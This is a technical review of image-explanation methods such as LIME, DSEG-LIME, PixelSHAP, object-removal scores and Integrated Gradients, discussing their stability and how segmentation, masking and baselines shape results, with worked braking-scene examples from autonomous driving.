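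For simple models the correct explanation is known, so researchers can test whether stable explanations are also accurate. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues, 2021) used logistic regression and naive Bayes, whose log odds (the logarithm of the ratio of one class's probability to the alternative's) are an exact sum of one term per feature. The paper compared these terms with explanations from LIME, KernelSHAP and a method that shuffles one feature at a time, on 20 tabular datasets. For logistic regression, LIME was by far the least stable, with a local Lipschitz score of 2.17, compared with 0.17 for KernelSHAP and 0.19 for shuffling. Yet LIME's explanations were the closest to the correct terms by both cosine and Euclidean similarity, although shuffling was better at getting the order of the terms right.

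Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues infer that stability and accuracy are separate properties and that researchers should measure both. Their evidence on stability is weaker than it looks. They created three neighbours per case by adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to features already scaled to that standard deviation. Such a neighbour is about 70% as far from the original as a randomly chosen case, so its correct explanation could well differ.

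## How the choice of image regions and their replacement changes the result

LIME divides the image into regions, covers some of them, and fits a regression with one coefficient per region. Dividing the image differently changes what the coefficients describe, even if the model, image and random seed stay the same. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (Telnoff, Boros and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the division as part of the explanation method. The division determines what each region shows, how many coefficients the regression estimates, and whether a partly covered image still makes sense.

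Quickshift, LIME's default algorithm for dividing an image into regions, estimates the density of pixels around each pixel in colour and position. It links each pixel to the nearest one with a higher density, cuts links above a maximum length, and makes each group that is still connected a region. A little sensor noise can change which neighbour a pixel links to, moving it and all the pixels linked through it to another group. A pedestrian's dark coat can therefore be its own region in one frame and part of the same region as the parked car behind it in the next. Changing Quickshift's settings, such as the maximum link length or the balance between colour and position, can also change the regions. Quickshift breaks ties at random, so an engineer has to fix its seed as well as LIME's to repeat a run exactly.

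*LIMEcraft* (2021), a paper on choosing regions by hand, attributes much of LIME's sensitivity to image noise to the automatic division of the image into regions. In its tests on partly hidden or noisy objects, automatic regions gave worse results than regions drawn with an expert's help. Hand-drawn regions don't change with image noise, but they depend on who draws them. After a crash, someone could lower a pedestrian's importance score by drawing the pedestrian as several regions.

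### A pedestrian in one region or in three

Garreau and Mardaoui calculate how splitting an object affects its score. Their model is a shape detector for greyscale images, which outputs 1 if every pixel of a fixed shape is brighter than a threshold, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the shape extends over p regions, and covering any of them darkens part of it below the threshold. The output is then 1 only when all p regions are visible. With fair coins, this happens in 1/2^p of all copies, and in 1/2^(p−1) of the copies that show one particular region. With a wide kernel, each region's coefficient is twice the difference between these two averages:

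2 (1/2^(p−1) − 1/2^p) = 1/2^(p−1)

A pedestrian who fits into one region scores 1. If the segmentation splits the pedestrian into head, torso and legs, each part scores 1/4 and the sum is 3/4, although the model hasn't changed. With six parts, each scores 1/32 and the sum is 3/16. LIME's default kernel width changes these scores little. In an image with 60 regions, for example, the head, torso and legs would each score about 0.26 rather than 1/4.

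The total can also rise. If any two of the three parts are enough for a detection, the output is 1 in half of all copies and in three quarters of those that show a given part. Each part then scores 1/2, so the total is 3/2.

Splitting one object can change the scores of others too. In the braking scene, the model brakes if it detects the pedestrian or the red light, and the two have equal scores. Suppose the pedestrian now covers three regions, and the model detects the pedestrian only when all three are visible:

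| | Pedestrian in one region | Pedestrian in three regions |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, pedestrian | 1/2 | 1/8 per part, 3/8 in total |
| LIME, red light | 1/2 | 7/8 |
| KernelSHAP, pedestrian | 1/2 | 1/12 per part, 1/4 in total |
| KernelSHAP, red light | 1/2 | 3/4 |

The LIME values are calculated with equal weights. KernelSHAP's attributions still add up to 1, but half of the pedestrian's share shifts to the red light. When regions appear in random order, the red light triggers braking unless it comes after all three parts of the pedestrian, which happens in a quarter of the orders. These values are exact, so drawing more copies would not restore the tie.

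Garreau and Mardaoui point out that the score halves even if only a sliver of the shape falls into a second region. If a pedestrian's shoe falls into a region of dark asphalt, that region and the rest of the pedestrian each score 1/2, so LIME colours the road as strongly as the person. A real network usually still detects a pedestrian whose shoe is hidden, so the effect on it should be smaller.

### Different divisions of real images

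Telnoff and colleagues measured how segmentation affects explanations of scanned-document classification. They trained ResNet-50, an image classifier, on 320,000 pages and used LIME to explain its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms. Besides Quickshift, they tried SLIC, which forms compact patches of similar colour, as well as plain grids and boxes around the text. They repeated each explanation with new randomly altered copies of the page and computed the rank correlation between runs. They also measured insertion, which uncovers regions from highest-ranked to lowest and records how quickly the class probability rises.

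| Regions | Rank correlation between runs | R² | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| SLIC | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Text boxes | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Text boxes and 4 × 4 grid | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Text boxes and 30 × 10 grid | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.27 |

The plain grid gave the most stable rankings, even though it is drawn without regard to the page's content. Adding finer grids to the text boxes made the rankings steadily less stable. This suggests that the number of regions matters more than their shape for agreement between runs. Shape seems to matter more for finding the evidence, since the text boxes did better than the plain grid on insertion. However, insertion generally favours coarse regions, because each step uncovers more of the page.

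The choice of regions also affected whether LIME revealed a fault in the classifier. The classifier had learned to use identification codes printed on the pages, a known flaw of this collection. LIME revealed this when the regions were text boxes but often obscured it when they were superpixels. Street scenes lack the regular layout of these pages, so the numbers themselves may not apply to them.

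In *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019), Schallner, Rabold and colleagues compared segmentation algorithms on biological images. Replacing Quickshift with an older algorithm improved their quality score by about 33%, and tuning Quickshift's settings improved it by about 37%. The settings can therefore matter as much as the choice of algorithm, and a study that reports only "LIME with Quickshift" leaves them out.

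### What it means to remove a region

A region's score also depends on what LIME replaces it with. For a linear model, the score is each pixel's weight times the difference between its original and replacement values, summed over the region. Suppose a brake light covers 100 pixels with an average red value of 0.9, and the model gives each pixel a weight of 0.01. Replacing the brake light with black gives it a score of 0.01 · 100 · (0.9 − 0) = 0.9, while replacing it with white gives −0.1. Replacing it with its own mean colour gives exactly 0, however much the individual pixels vary, because their differences from the mean cancel out.

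All three scores are correct, but they measure different things. Filling the region with black compares the lit lamp with a dark one, and filling it with white compares the lit lamp with an overexposed one. Filling it with the mean colour tests only whether the pattern inside the region matters, and this model responds to brightness alone.

Garreau and Mardaoui's general formula implies that, with neural networks as with linear models, a region that already resembles its replacement can have a coefficient close to zero even though the model relies on it. Superpixels make this more likely when LIME uses its default replacement, the superpixel's mean colour, because Quickshift groups pixels of similar colour. The side of a white van, for example, is nearly uniform, so replacing it with its mean colour barely changes the image.

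*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) compares three other replacements, each with its own weaknesses. The average colour of the dataset barely changes a pixel that is already close to it. Random noise destroys the spatial pattern in a large region but, like the average colour, tends to add sharp detail that wasn't in the image. Blur avoids adding sharp detail, but the outline of a large object such as a lorry can remain.

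The model may also react to the replacement itself. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) reports that some trained agents mistook a blurred patch for the target they had to reach. Using an average of many recorded frames as the replacement gave cleaner maps. In an example from *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers* (2020), a classifier's confidence in its label for a bird fell when grey covered parts of the background. The paper attributes the fall to the unnatural look of the altered image, not to the importance of the background. A driving model could similarly slow the car because a grey patch looks like the back of a lorry.

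Researchers have no agreed rule for choosing what replaces an image region. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) finds no systematic pattern in the literature, and *Back to the Baseline* (2025) tests eleven replacements, including random colours and shuffled pixels. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) cites work that got unreliable results from filling with zeros and concluded that the replacement must suit the task. "Zero" is also ambiguous, because many networks take images from which the software has already subtracted the average colour. A zero inserted before this step is black, while one inserted afterwards is the average colour of the dataset.

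Tan and colleagues compared LIME's explanations of the same photographs when it replaced regions with black, white, red, blue, yellow or the region's mean colour. Even with more than 2,000 perturbed copies, the average Jaccard index for the single top region stayed below 0.7, so in over 30% of comparisons two replacements gave different top regions. Some of this may be sampling noise, because in the same paper LIME's explanations also varied between random seeds when the kernel was narrow.

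### Generated backgrounds and local noise

Inpainting removes an object more realistically by having a generative model fill its place with a plausible background. Agarwal and Nguyen introduced this for LIME in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019), in a version known as LIME-G. *Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) presents a successor, LILI, which uses a newer inpainting model. In its motivating example, a photograph of a band-aid, LILI ranked the band-aid first, while LIME failed to do so with any of the eight fixed replacement rules tried, including black, the region's own mean colour and the mean colour of its neighbours.

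Lindl and colleagues also measured how realistic the altered images were, using the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the internal activations that real and altered images produce in a network. Lower values mean a closer match. LILI scored 6.7, LIME's mean colour 30.5 and LIME-G 56.5. By this measure, the older inpainting model in LIME-G produced less natural images than plain patches of colour.

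Inpainting can also redraw the object it is meant to remove. In a photograph of rose hips, a few pixels at the edge of the fruit lay outside the covered region, and the inpainting model used them to redraw the fruit. Lindl and colleagues prevented this by widening every covered region by a few pixels. This works for large objects, but a distant pedestrian may be only ten pixels wide. A margin of eight pixels on each side makes the covered area 26 pixels wide, so most of what LIME removes is background or a neighbouring object.

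Tan and colleagues do not replace image regions at all, partly because LIME's copies are so far from the original. The distance they found, about 0.7 times the image's length, also depends on the replacement. An image's length is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. Painting half the image black removes about half of that sum, so the distance between the copy and the original is about √½, or 0.71, times the image's length. Mean colours, LIME's default, would change the image much less, because the pixels in a superpixel are already close to their mean. The figure of 0.7 therefore fits black replacement better than mean colours.

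They also object that LIME tests only changes that move the image towards the replacement. If the replacement is black, no copy is brighter than the original, so the surrogate describes only how the model responds to darkening. The random noise in GLIME-Gauss changes the image in every direction, but the explanation then depends on the size of the changes. Tan and colleagues tried Laplace and uniform noise as well, and the best choice varied with the size of the neighbourhood they wanted to explain. An engineer who wants to know what would happen without the cyclist still needs a replacement for that part of the image.

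### Regions from a segmentation model

DSEG-LIME keeps LIME's regression but replaces Quickshift with a neural network that outlines objects. In *Beyond Pixels*, Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024) mainly use the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which can outline the contents of many kinds of images without further training. They prompt SAM with a grid of 32 by 32 points and discard outlines smaller than 500 pixels. The remaining outlines often overlap, for instance when one surrounds a person and another surrounds the person's jacket.

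DSEG-LIME computes what share of one outlined region lies inside another and uses this to build a tree with whole objects at the top and their parts below. It first uses only the whole objects, adds any leftover pixels to the nearest region, and runs LIME as usual. A user who wants more detail can have DSEG-LIME split the highest-scoring objects into their parts and run LIME again.

The minimum region size matters for street scenes because small objects can fall below it. With a minimum of 500 pixels, a distant traffic light that covers only 64 pixels (8 by 8) in a 720 by 1280 photograph would be merged into a neighbouring region and never get its own score. Users can lower the minimum, but this increases the number of regions.

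Knab and colleagues tested DSEG-LIME on 100 images, of which 97 were photographs from ImageNet and COCO, two public collections, and three came from an image generator. The main model was EfficientNetB4, an image classifier, and LIME drew 256 copies per explanation. They adjusted four conventional segmentation algorithms to produce about as many regions as SAM, which averaged 21 per image. The table gives their results for plain LIME:

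| Regions | Class changes when the highlighted part is hidden | Class stays when only that part is visible | Class changes when it is hidden, after adding noise | Spread over 16 runs | Average user rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM (DSEG-LIME) | 72 | 77 | 68 | 0.010 | 4.16 |
| SLIC | 39 | 74 | 40 | 0.011 | 3.01 |
| Quickshift | 33 | 68 | 32 | 0.011 | 1.99 |
| Felzenszwalb | 43 | 71 | 39 | 0.012 | 3.25 |
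| Watershed | 44 | 79 | 48 | 0.012 | 2.59 |

The first three columns of numbers count images out of 100. DSEG-LIME's advantage is clearest in the first, where hiding the part it highlighted changed the predicted class for 72 images, compared with 33 to 44 for the other algorithms. DSEG-LIME highlighted somewhat larger areas, which helps on this test, but the difference from SLIC was small. A more likely reason for the advantage is that hiding the highlighted superpixels covers only part of a dog, for example, and leaves enough for the classifier to recognise it.

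The spread, measured as the average standard deviation of the coefficients over 16 runs, hardly differs between the algorithms. On the ResNet-101 classifier, DSEG-LIME's spread was slightly larger than that of most alternatives (0.021 compared with 0.018 to 0.019). On a vision transformer, DSEG-LIME had the smallest spread, at 0.013. Since all the algorithms produced similar numbers of regions, object-shaped regions alone seem to do little to improve sampling stability.

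Splitting objects into parts made the results worse. When the most important objects were divided, hiding the highlighted part changed the class for 45 images instead of 72, and the spread rose from 0.010 to 0.014. This may be because splitting an object can lower the score of every part, as in the shape-detector calculation.

Knab and colleagues removed image regions one at a time, from the most to the least important, and measured how long the classifier's confidence lasted, with lower scores being better. DSEG-LIME scored 1.12 with plain LIME, worse than SLIC at 0.81, but between 0.44 and 0.50 with three other variants of LIME. This difference is hard to explain, given that the variants gave nearly identical results on most other measures.

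In the user study, 87 people compared explanations of 20 images and rated them from 1 to 5. They gave DSEG-LIME the top rating in 1,042 of 1,740 cases, or 60%. But participants judged which picture best explained the predicted concept, and they had no way to check what the classifier had used. A clean outline of a guitar looks like a good explanation of "guitar" even if the classifier relied on the stage behind it. Knab and colleagues acknowledge that an intuitive explanation may not reflect how the model works.

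Knab and colleagues also report that DSEG-LIME failed completely on a photograph of a hermit crab on sand. SAM made the whole image a single region, so LIME had nothing to compare. SLIC divided the same image well enough for an explanation. They expect similar trouble where meaningful regions require specialist knowledge. DSEG-LIME is also slower, taking 28.5 seconds per explanation in the main test, compared with 16.1 with SLIC.

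### How much noise object regions remove

Object-shaped regions can reduce sampling noise by making the model easier to describe as a weighted sum. When the pedestrian fits into one region, LIME's surrogate reproduces the shape detector exactly, so its coefficients have no sampling noise. If the pedestrian covers three regions instead, the surrogate has an R² of 3/7 and its errors have a variance of 1/16. With 1,000 copies, every coefficient in the image then has a standard error of 0.016, including those of the sky and the trees.

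Using whole objects as regions only helps with noise that arises within an object. In the braking scene, the pedestrian and the red light are already whole regions, yet the standard error is also 0.016. This is because either one is enough to make the model brake, and changing the region outlines cannot remove that interaction.

Having fewer regions also helps because it leaves fewer irrelevant ones that could enter LIME's top five. If only two regions matter, the other three places are filled from 19 irrelevant regions when there are 21 in total, and from 58 when there are 60. Knab and colleagues counted how many coefficients changed sign during repeated calculations with SLICE, another stabilised version of LIME. The average was 2.6 per image with DSEG-LIME and 31.3 with Quickshift, which produced many more regions in this test. The similarity of the rankings was about the same for both.

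The explanation depends on the segmenter. If SAM misses a pedestrian in a dark street, the pedestrian becomes part of the background and can't receive a separate score. This may well happen in the frames where the driving model also performs poorly, which are often the ones an engineer wants to explain. Segmentation can also hide causes of braking that aren't objects. For example, if one region contains the whole road, its score can't show that the model reacted to a shadow on the road.

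SAM's outlines may also change between nearly identical frames. Knab and colleagues' noise test doesn't measure this, only whether the highlighted part still determines the class. An engineer comparing two frames can use the first frame's outlines for both if little has moved. For a single frame, it is useful to compare the results from two segmenters and two replacements. If the pedestrian ranks first in all four combinations, the ranking probably doesn't depend on either choice.

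## How importance is assigned to objects in driving scenes

An object-level explanation gives each object in a street scene, such as a pedestrian or a traffic light, one number for its contribution to the model's output. DSEG-LIME computes these numbers by fitting a surrogate model to object-shaped regions. Several methods for driving scenes use no surrogate. They either remove objects and record how the output changes, or follow gradients from the output back to the objects.

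### Why pixel maps are hard to read in traffic

Zablocki and colleagues point out that the pixels of a street image don't express concepts such as "pedestrian". A pixel map therefore locates the influential parts of the image without identifying them. This is a particular problem in traffic, where objects overlap and many are of the same kind. *Understanding Decision-Making of Autonomous Driving via Semantic Attribution* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a traffic light that overlaps a building in the image. The coloured patch covers both, so nobody can tell which of them influenced the decision. *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (Goldshmidt, 2025) considers a model that outputs "A pedestrian is crossing the street" when several pedestrians are in view. A map that blends them doesn't show which one led to the sentence.

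Crowded maps can also mislead. In *Toward Explainable End-to-End Driving Models via Simplified Objectification Constraints*, Zhang, Deguchi and colleagues show a map for a wrong driving prediction. The map looks convincing because it highlights the nearby vehicle on the left that a person would expect to matter. It also highlights the distant vehicle on the right that caused the error, but this is easy to overlook among the many other highlights. They argue that only a few objects should stand out, and that people would rather see "vehicle" as the reason for braking than an undefined area.

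An object-level importance score requires a detector or segmenter to find the objects, a way to remove an object from the image, a measure of how much the model's output changes as a result, and a rule for dividing credit among the objects. The credit rule has received the least attention, although it can determine whether a pedestrian gets a high score or none.

### Early experiments on driving networks

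Researchers intervened on driving images before anyone applied Shapley values to the objects in them. Kim and Canny (2017) trained a steering network with attention, a built-in mechanism that weights some parts of the image more than others. They grouped the heavily weighted parts into blobs, masked one blob at a time and kept those whose removal changed the steering. Some blobs had no real influence, so the attention map alone would have been misleading.

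In the same year, Bojarski and colleagues tested a saliency method on PilotNet, Nvidia's steering network, by moving parts of the image sideways. Shifting only the salient regions changed the steering nearly as much as shifting the whole image, while shifting only the background had a much smaller effect. This was good evidence that the salient regions mattered as a group, but it didn't score individual objects.

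Single-object removal scores an object by how much a model's output changes when only that object is removed from the scene. Li and colleagues (2020) used it to look for the object that makes a driver stop. They removed one road user at a time from the input to a model that predicts "go" or "stop", and picked the one whose removal most increased the model's confidence in "go".

### Two causes for one stop

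Removing one object at a time fails when either of two objects is enough to produce the output. In the braking scene, removing only the pedestrian or only the red light leaves the output at 1, so each gets a score of 0, the same as the tree. A search for the single object that caused the stop would find nothing, or would select an object based on tiny fluctuations in the output.

Shapley values give the pedestrian and the red light 1/2 each. If a passing lorry hides one of them, the scores change as follows:

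| Visible in the scene | Pedestrian, removal | Red light, removal | Pedestrian, Shapley | Red light, Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Only the pedestrian | 1 | – | 1 | – |
| Only the red light | – | 1 | – | 1 |

When the lorry covers the light, the pedestrian's removal score jumps from 0 to 1, although the pedestrian hasn't moved and the model brakes in both frames. Both scores are correct, because the model would have braked without the pedestrian in the first frame but not in the second. The pedestrian's Shapley value also changes, but by half as much.

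The same holds for gradual changes. Let p and l be numbers between 0 and 1 that describe how strongly the pedestrian and the red light register in the network, and let the braking output be

f = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − l)

Removing the pedestrian lowers this output by p(1 − l), while the pedestrian's Shapley value is p(1 − l/2). With p = 1, the output is 1 for any l, but if glare reduces l from 1 to 0.5, the pedestrian's removal score rises from 0 to 0.5 and its Shapley value rises from 0.5 to 0.75. In this model, single-object removal is twice as sensitive as the Shapley value to changes in the other cause.

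Removal scores are still the better choice for some purposes. Unlike Shapley values, they distinguish cases where either cause is enough from cases where both are needed, because each cause scores 1 only in the second case. They are also more useful to an investigator who wants to know whether the car would have braked without the pedestrian, since they measure this directly.

Removing objects in pairs fixes the most common failure with little computation. Removing both the pedestrian and the light drops the output from 1 to 0, which shows that either can replace the other. A scene with ten objects needs 55 images (10 single removals and 45 pairs), compared with 1,024 for all combinations. Removing pairs won't detect three causes that can each replace the others.

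### From masked objects to Shapley values

Goldshmidt introduced PixelSHAP, which explains vision-language models by applying Shapley values to the objects in an image. These models take an image and a text question and answer in text. *Understanding What Vision-Language Models See in Traffic* (2025) applies the method to driving scenes.

Goldshmidt first finds the objects, using the detector GroundingDINO to draw boxes around them and the Segment Anything Model to trace their outlines. PixelSHAP masks each object on its own, then random combinations of objects. The vision-language model answers the same question about every altered image.

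PixelSHAP scores each new text answer by its similarity to the original answer. A separate model converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the score v is the cosine of the angle between the new and original embeddings. The original answer therefore has a score of 1. PixelSHAP applies the usual Shapley formula to these scores.

Suppose a scene contains only a pedestrian and a red light. The similarity is 1 with both visible, 0.9 with only the pedestrian, 0.7 with only the light and 0.4 with neither. The pedestrian adds 0.5 when it appears first (0.9 − 0.4) and 0.3 when it appears second (1 − 0.7), so its Shapley value is the average, 0.4. The light adds 0.3 when it appears first and 0.1 when it appears second, so its value is 0.2. The two values add up to 0.6, the difference in similarity between the full scene and the empty one.

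The similarity score reflects wording as well as the driving decision. If the original answer is "Stop for the pedestrian and the red light", masking the pedestrian may change it to "Stop for the red light". The similarity falls even though the decision is the same, so the method assigns importance to the pedestrian. This can be useful because removing one object at a time and checking only the braking output would miss that cause. The score can also stay high when the decision changes. "It is safe to proceed" and "It is not safe to proceed" give opposite advice, but an embedding may place them close together because they share most of their words. To measure the decision alone, an engineer should ask for a yes-or-no answer and score that.

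PixelSHAP calculates differences between similarities, whereas KernelSHAP obtains Shapley values by fitting a weighted regression. Because PixelSHAP doesn't fit a surrogate, it has no kernel width or R². Its results still depend on which combinations it samples and how many.

The traffic paper is inconsistent about the number of queries. It gives 100 to 300 for a scene with 10 to 15 objects, but also two to three times the number of objects, which would be 20 to 45. At the lower figure, between a third and a half of the queries mask just one object, so the result could be close to single-object removal. Goldshmidt defends starting with single removals by citing their 92% correlation with exact Shapley values, but that figure comes from TokenSHAP, an earlier method that scores the words of a prompt. Goldshmidt also writes that the PixelSHAP experiments showed a correlation of over 90%, but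 reports no results for this. A high average correlation also doesn't rule out errors in individual scenes, such as the braking scene, where single removals give 0 and 0 instead of 1/2 and 1/2.

Goldshmidt gives the exact formula for Shapley values but not the formula for estimating them from a sample of combinations. If the software includes each object independently with probability one half, and scores an object by the average similarity with it minus the average without it, then it estimates Banzhaf values. LIME does the same with a wide kernel. Banzhaf and Shapley values agree when there are two objects but can differ widely when many objects could each produce the same answer.

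### Three ways to hide an object

Goldshmidt compares three masks, including precise and bounding-box masks. A precise mask covers only the pixels inside the object's outline. It leaves neighbouring objects intact, but the model may still recognise a person from the silhouette. A bounding-box mask covers the whole rectangle around the object. This hides the silhouette but often also hides parts of neighbouring objects, so the score may include their influence.

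The third mask, Bounding Box with Overlap Avoidance (BBOA), covers the target's bounding box and then uncovers the visible parts of any other object inside it. Goldshmidt argues that this hides the target completely and leaves its neighbours visible. That works for a pedestrian in front of an empty road, but if the pedestrian is in front of a parked car, BBOA uncovers the car up to the pedestrian's edge. This reveals part of the pedestrian's silhouette, which the box was supposed to hide.

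Goldshmidt's results on COCO photographs show why a larger change in output doesn't mean a better mask. With GPT-4o, masking the highest-scoring object lowered the similarity by 30.3 using plain boxes, 27.6 using BBOA and 24.8 using precise masks. But plain boxes ranked the correct object first in only 53% of cases, compared with 61% for BBOA and 58% for precise masks. Boxes remove more of the image, so the answer changes more whether or not the masked object matters.

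### PixelSHAP's results on driving scenes

The traffic paper tests PixelSHAP on 250 street images from the Berkeley DeepDrive collection. Three annotators picked a random object in each image and wrote a question that requires looking at it, such as "Which vehicle poses the greatest safety concern?" The paper keeps only scenes on which the annotators largely agreed. The table shows how often, in percent, the highest-scoring object was the annotated one. RISE-Objects also masks random sets of objects, but scores the objects by the rule of RISE, an older method for scoring pixels.

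| Model | BBOA | Precise mask | Bounding box | RISE-Objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.8 | 59.2 | 55.7 | 43.1 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | 64.7 | 62.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 48.9 | 48.2 | 45.6 | 41.3 |
| LLaMA-3.2-11B-Vision | 55.8 | 56.1 | 53.4 | 44.8 |

Always choosing the largest object would be right in 38.4% of cases, and choosing the most central one in 31.7%. PixelSHAP clearly does better than both. The advantage of BBOA over precise masks is less certain. The paper describes it as typically 3 to 8 percentage points, but on driving scenes it is 4.6, 2.6, 0.7 and −0.3 points. With 250 images, a percentage near 60 has a standard error of about 3 points, so the two smallest differences can't be distinguished from sampling error.

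These percentages measure agreement with people, not fidelity to the model. If a model answers a question about a cyclist by relying on a nearby sign, a correct explanation would rank the sign first and count as a failure. Goldshmidt interprets the two commercial models' higher scores as evidence that they attend more precisely to the relevant objects. That may be true, but the scores could also be higher because PixelSHAP works better on models that give clear and consistent answers.

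The traffic paper also reports results on 250 COCO photographs and states that human annotators chose the objects and wrote the questions. Its percentages for the top object and the top three match Goldshmidt's to the second decimal for all four models and all three masks, but Goldshmidt used GPT-4o for both tasks. Both papers apparently report the same experiment, and at least one describes it incorrectly, which is a reason for caution about the driving results too.

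### No evidence that two runs agree

Neither PixelSHAP paper compares repeated explanations of the same image, so PixelSHAP's sampling stability is unknown. Its explanations could vary because it randomly chooses which combinations of objects to mask. They could also vary because many vision-language models choose their words partly at random. Such a model can give different answers for the same unmasked image, and the similarity between those answers would then be below 1.

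Goldshmidt reports standard errors, such as 60.56 ± 0.39, but doesn't explain what they measure. If the test used 250 photographs, as the traffic paper reports, differences between photographs alone would give a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The much smaller figure may come from repeating the whole test, but that would show only that the overall percentage is stable. If two runs are each right on 60% of images, the images that both get right could be as few as 20% of the total.

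The closest thing to a stability test is an experiment in the traffic paper that distorted the boundaries of the object masks by 10 to 30%. Performance fell by 8 to 15%, which the paper calls reasonable robustness. The result shows that the segmenter's accuracy affects performance, but not how often a distorted outline changes which object is ranked most important. The paper also reports worse performance in scenes with more than 15 objects, and a busy junction can easily have that many.

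An engineer could easily measure how much of the variation comes from the vision-language model by explaining 50 images five times each under two conditions and comparing the results. The first condition would fix the combinations, and the second would store the model's answers and reuse them whenever a combination recurs.

### Pixel maps against object scores on driving networks

Zhang, Deguchi and colleagues at Nagoya University make the fairest comparison of the two kinds of explanation in *Comprehensive Evaluation of End-to-End Driving Model Explanations for Autonomous Vehicles*. They used 500 two-frame clips, labelled for whether the car could accelerate, steer left or steer right, and trained three networks on these labels. LRCN-18 and LRCN-50 process the frames one by one and then combine them, while a 3D-CNN processes both frames together.

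Single-object removal is an object-level method that masks the bounding box of one vehicle, lane, pedestrian or traffic light and measures how much the prediction changes. It was compared with three gradient-based pixel methods: Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and a plain gradient map.

To compare fidelity, Zhang and colleagues masked the most important parts of each image and measured how well the new predictions matched the original ones, using the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect match. A lower score means the masked parts mattered more to the predictions. Covering three cars hides more of the image than covering a few hundred pixels, so they compared methods only at equal masked area. They then added up the F1 scores over all areas from 1% to 60% of the image, because the objects never covered more than 60%.

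People judged the explanations in two ways. In one test, participants saw only the parts that an explanation ranked highest and had to decide which actions were possible. In the other, they rated the maps from 1 to 5. The table sets object removal beside the best pixel method for each network:

| Network | Masking score, object / best pixel (lower is better) | Match from partial images, object / best pixel | Rating, object / best pixel |
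|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN-18 | 30.9 / 32.0 | 74.6% / 73.7% | 4.20 / 3.43 |
| LRCN-50 | 40.0 / 42.2 | 75.1% / 73.5% | 3.52 / 2.99 |
| 3D-CNN | 33.4 / 38.6 | 75.7% / 73.9% | 3.82 / 3.24 |

Object removal did best in every comparison, but most of the margins are small. On LRCN-18, dividing the masking scores by 60 gives an average F1 of about 0.52 for object removal and 0.53 for Integrated Gradients. The ratings differ more, but they come from only five people, with at least three judging each case. The raters may also have favored a box around a car because it looks tidier than scattered pixels, regardless of what the network used.

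Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the masking test favours object removal, because the method picks out objects whose masking changes the prediction, and the test then masks those same objects and checks whether the prediction changes. They also note that masking a larger area tends to change the prediction more, so large objects get high scores. They see this as an advantage in driving, since large objects are usually close. But a child at the kerb is small and close, so a score that partly measures size would underrate the child.

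Redundant causes should not have put object removal at a disadvantage to a plain gradient map in this test, because both methods give each cause 0. In the formula f = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − l), the gradient for the pedestrian is 1 − l, which is 0 when the light is fully visible. Integrated Gradients avoids this by following the output along a path that starts from an empty scene.

Object removal has perfect sampling stability because it has no random step. Its score for a given frame changes only if the network, the boxes or the mask changes.

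### Following gradients back to objects

Integrated Gradients is a case of Aumann-Shapley attribution, a version of Shapley values for quantities that can grow gradually. Instead of switching objects on in random orders, it moves the input along a path μ(t) from a starting point with no information, at t = 0, to the actual input, at t = 1. The attribution of feature i adds up the effect of its changes along the way:

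φ_i = ∫ (∂f/∂μ_i) · (dμ_i/dt) dt, from t = 0 to t = 1

The attributions add up to the difference between the model's output at the end of the path and its output at the start. The method doesn't use random coalitions, so a rerun with the same starting point and path gives the same answer. But it needs gradients, and therefore access to the inside of the network, which a manufacturer has and an outside assessor may not. For GPT-4o and Gemini, nobody outside the companies that developed them has this access.

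Shi and colleagues extend these gradients from pixels to objects. They trained BlobGAN, an image generator, to describe street scenes as elliptical blobs, each with a position, size, angle and appearance. The generator turns the blobs into an image, the driving network turns the image into a decision, and the gradients run back through both. An engineer sees a bar chart with entries such as "road" and "front car". The names come partly from matching blobs to labelled street images and partly from manual work. The driving network processes the generated image, so anything missing from that image can't receive an attribution.

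The method led Shi and colleagues to a fault in the network, which in one scene chose to drive forward, apparently because of a green reflection on a building. They tested this suspicion by adding red circles to the front view, and 27.6% of decisions across the validation images were then wrong. They don't report the error rate without the circles, so the size of the effect is unclear. Still, testing the explanation by altering the images is more convincing than the bar chart alone.

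Although no sampling is involved, the importance assigned to each object depends on the path, even when the integral is exact. In the smooth braking model, a straight path raises p and l together from 0 to 1 and gives the pedestrian and the red light 1/2 each. A path that raises p first and then l gives the pedestrian 1 and the light 0. The total is the same for all paths. Shi and colleagues write that the choice of path should ideally make no difference and attribute any difference to the approximation of the integral, but the example shows that approximation can't be the only reason.

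The Semantic-Informed Aumann-Shapley path changes the image in ten stages. Each stage moves the pixels with the smallest gradients and the lowest blob scores to their final values, which builds up each object from the outside in. This is a reasonable way to reduce noise, but it also determines which cause gets credit when two overlap.

*Traffic Scene-Informed Attribution of Autonomous Driving Decisions*, a follow-up by Shi, Li and colleagues, shows how much the choice of path and starting point matters on a camera-based driving network. Their new path and starting point scored 0.82 on Sensitivity-n, one of their measures, which reflects how closely the attributions track the actual effects of features on the output. A straight path lowered the score to 0.72. Keeping the new path but starting from zeros, Gaussian noise or uniform noise gave 0.75, 0.73 and 0.71. The starting point plays the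 same role as the replacement in LIME, and using noise for it reintroduces randomness.

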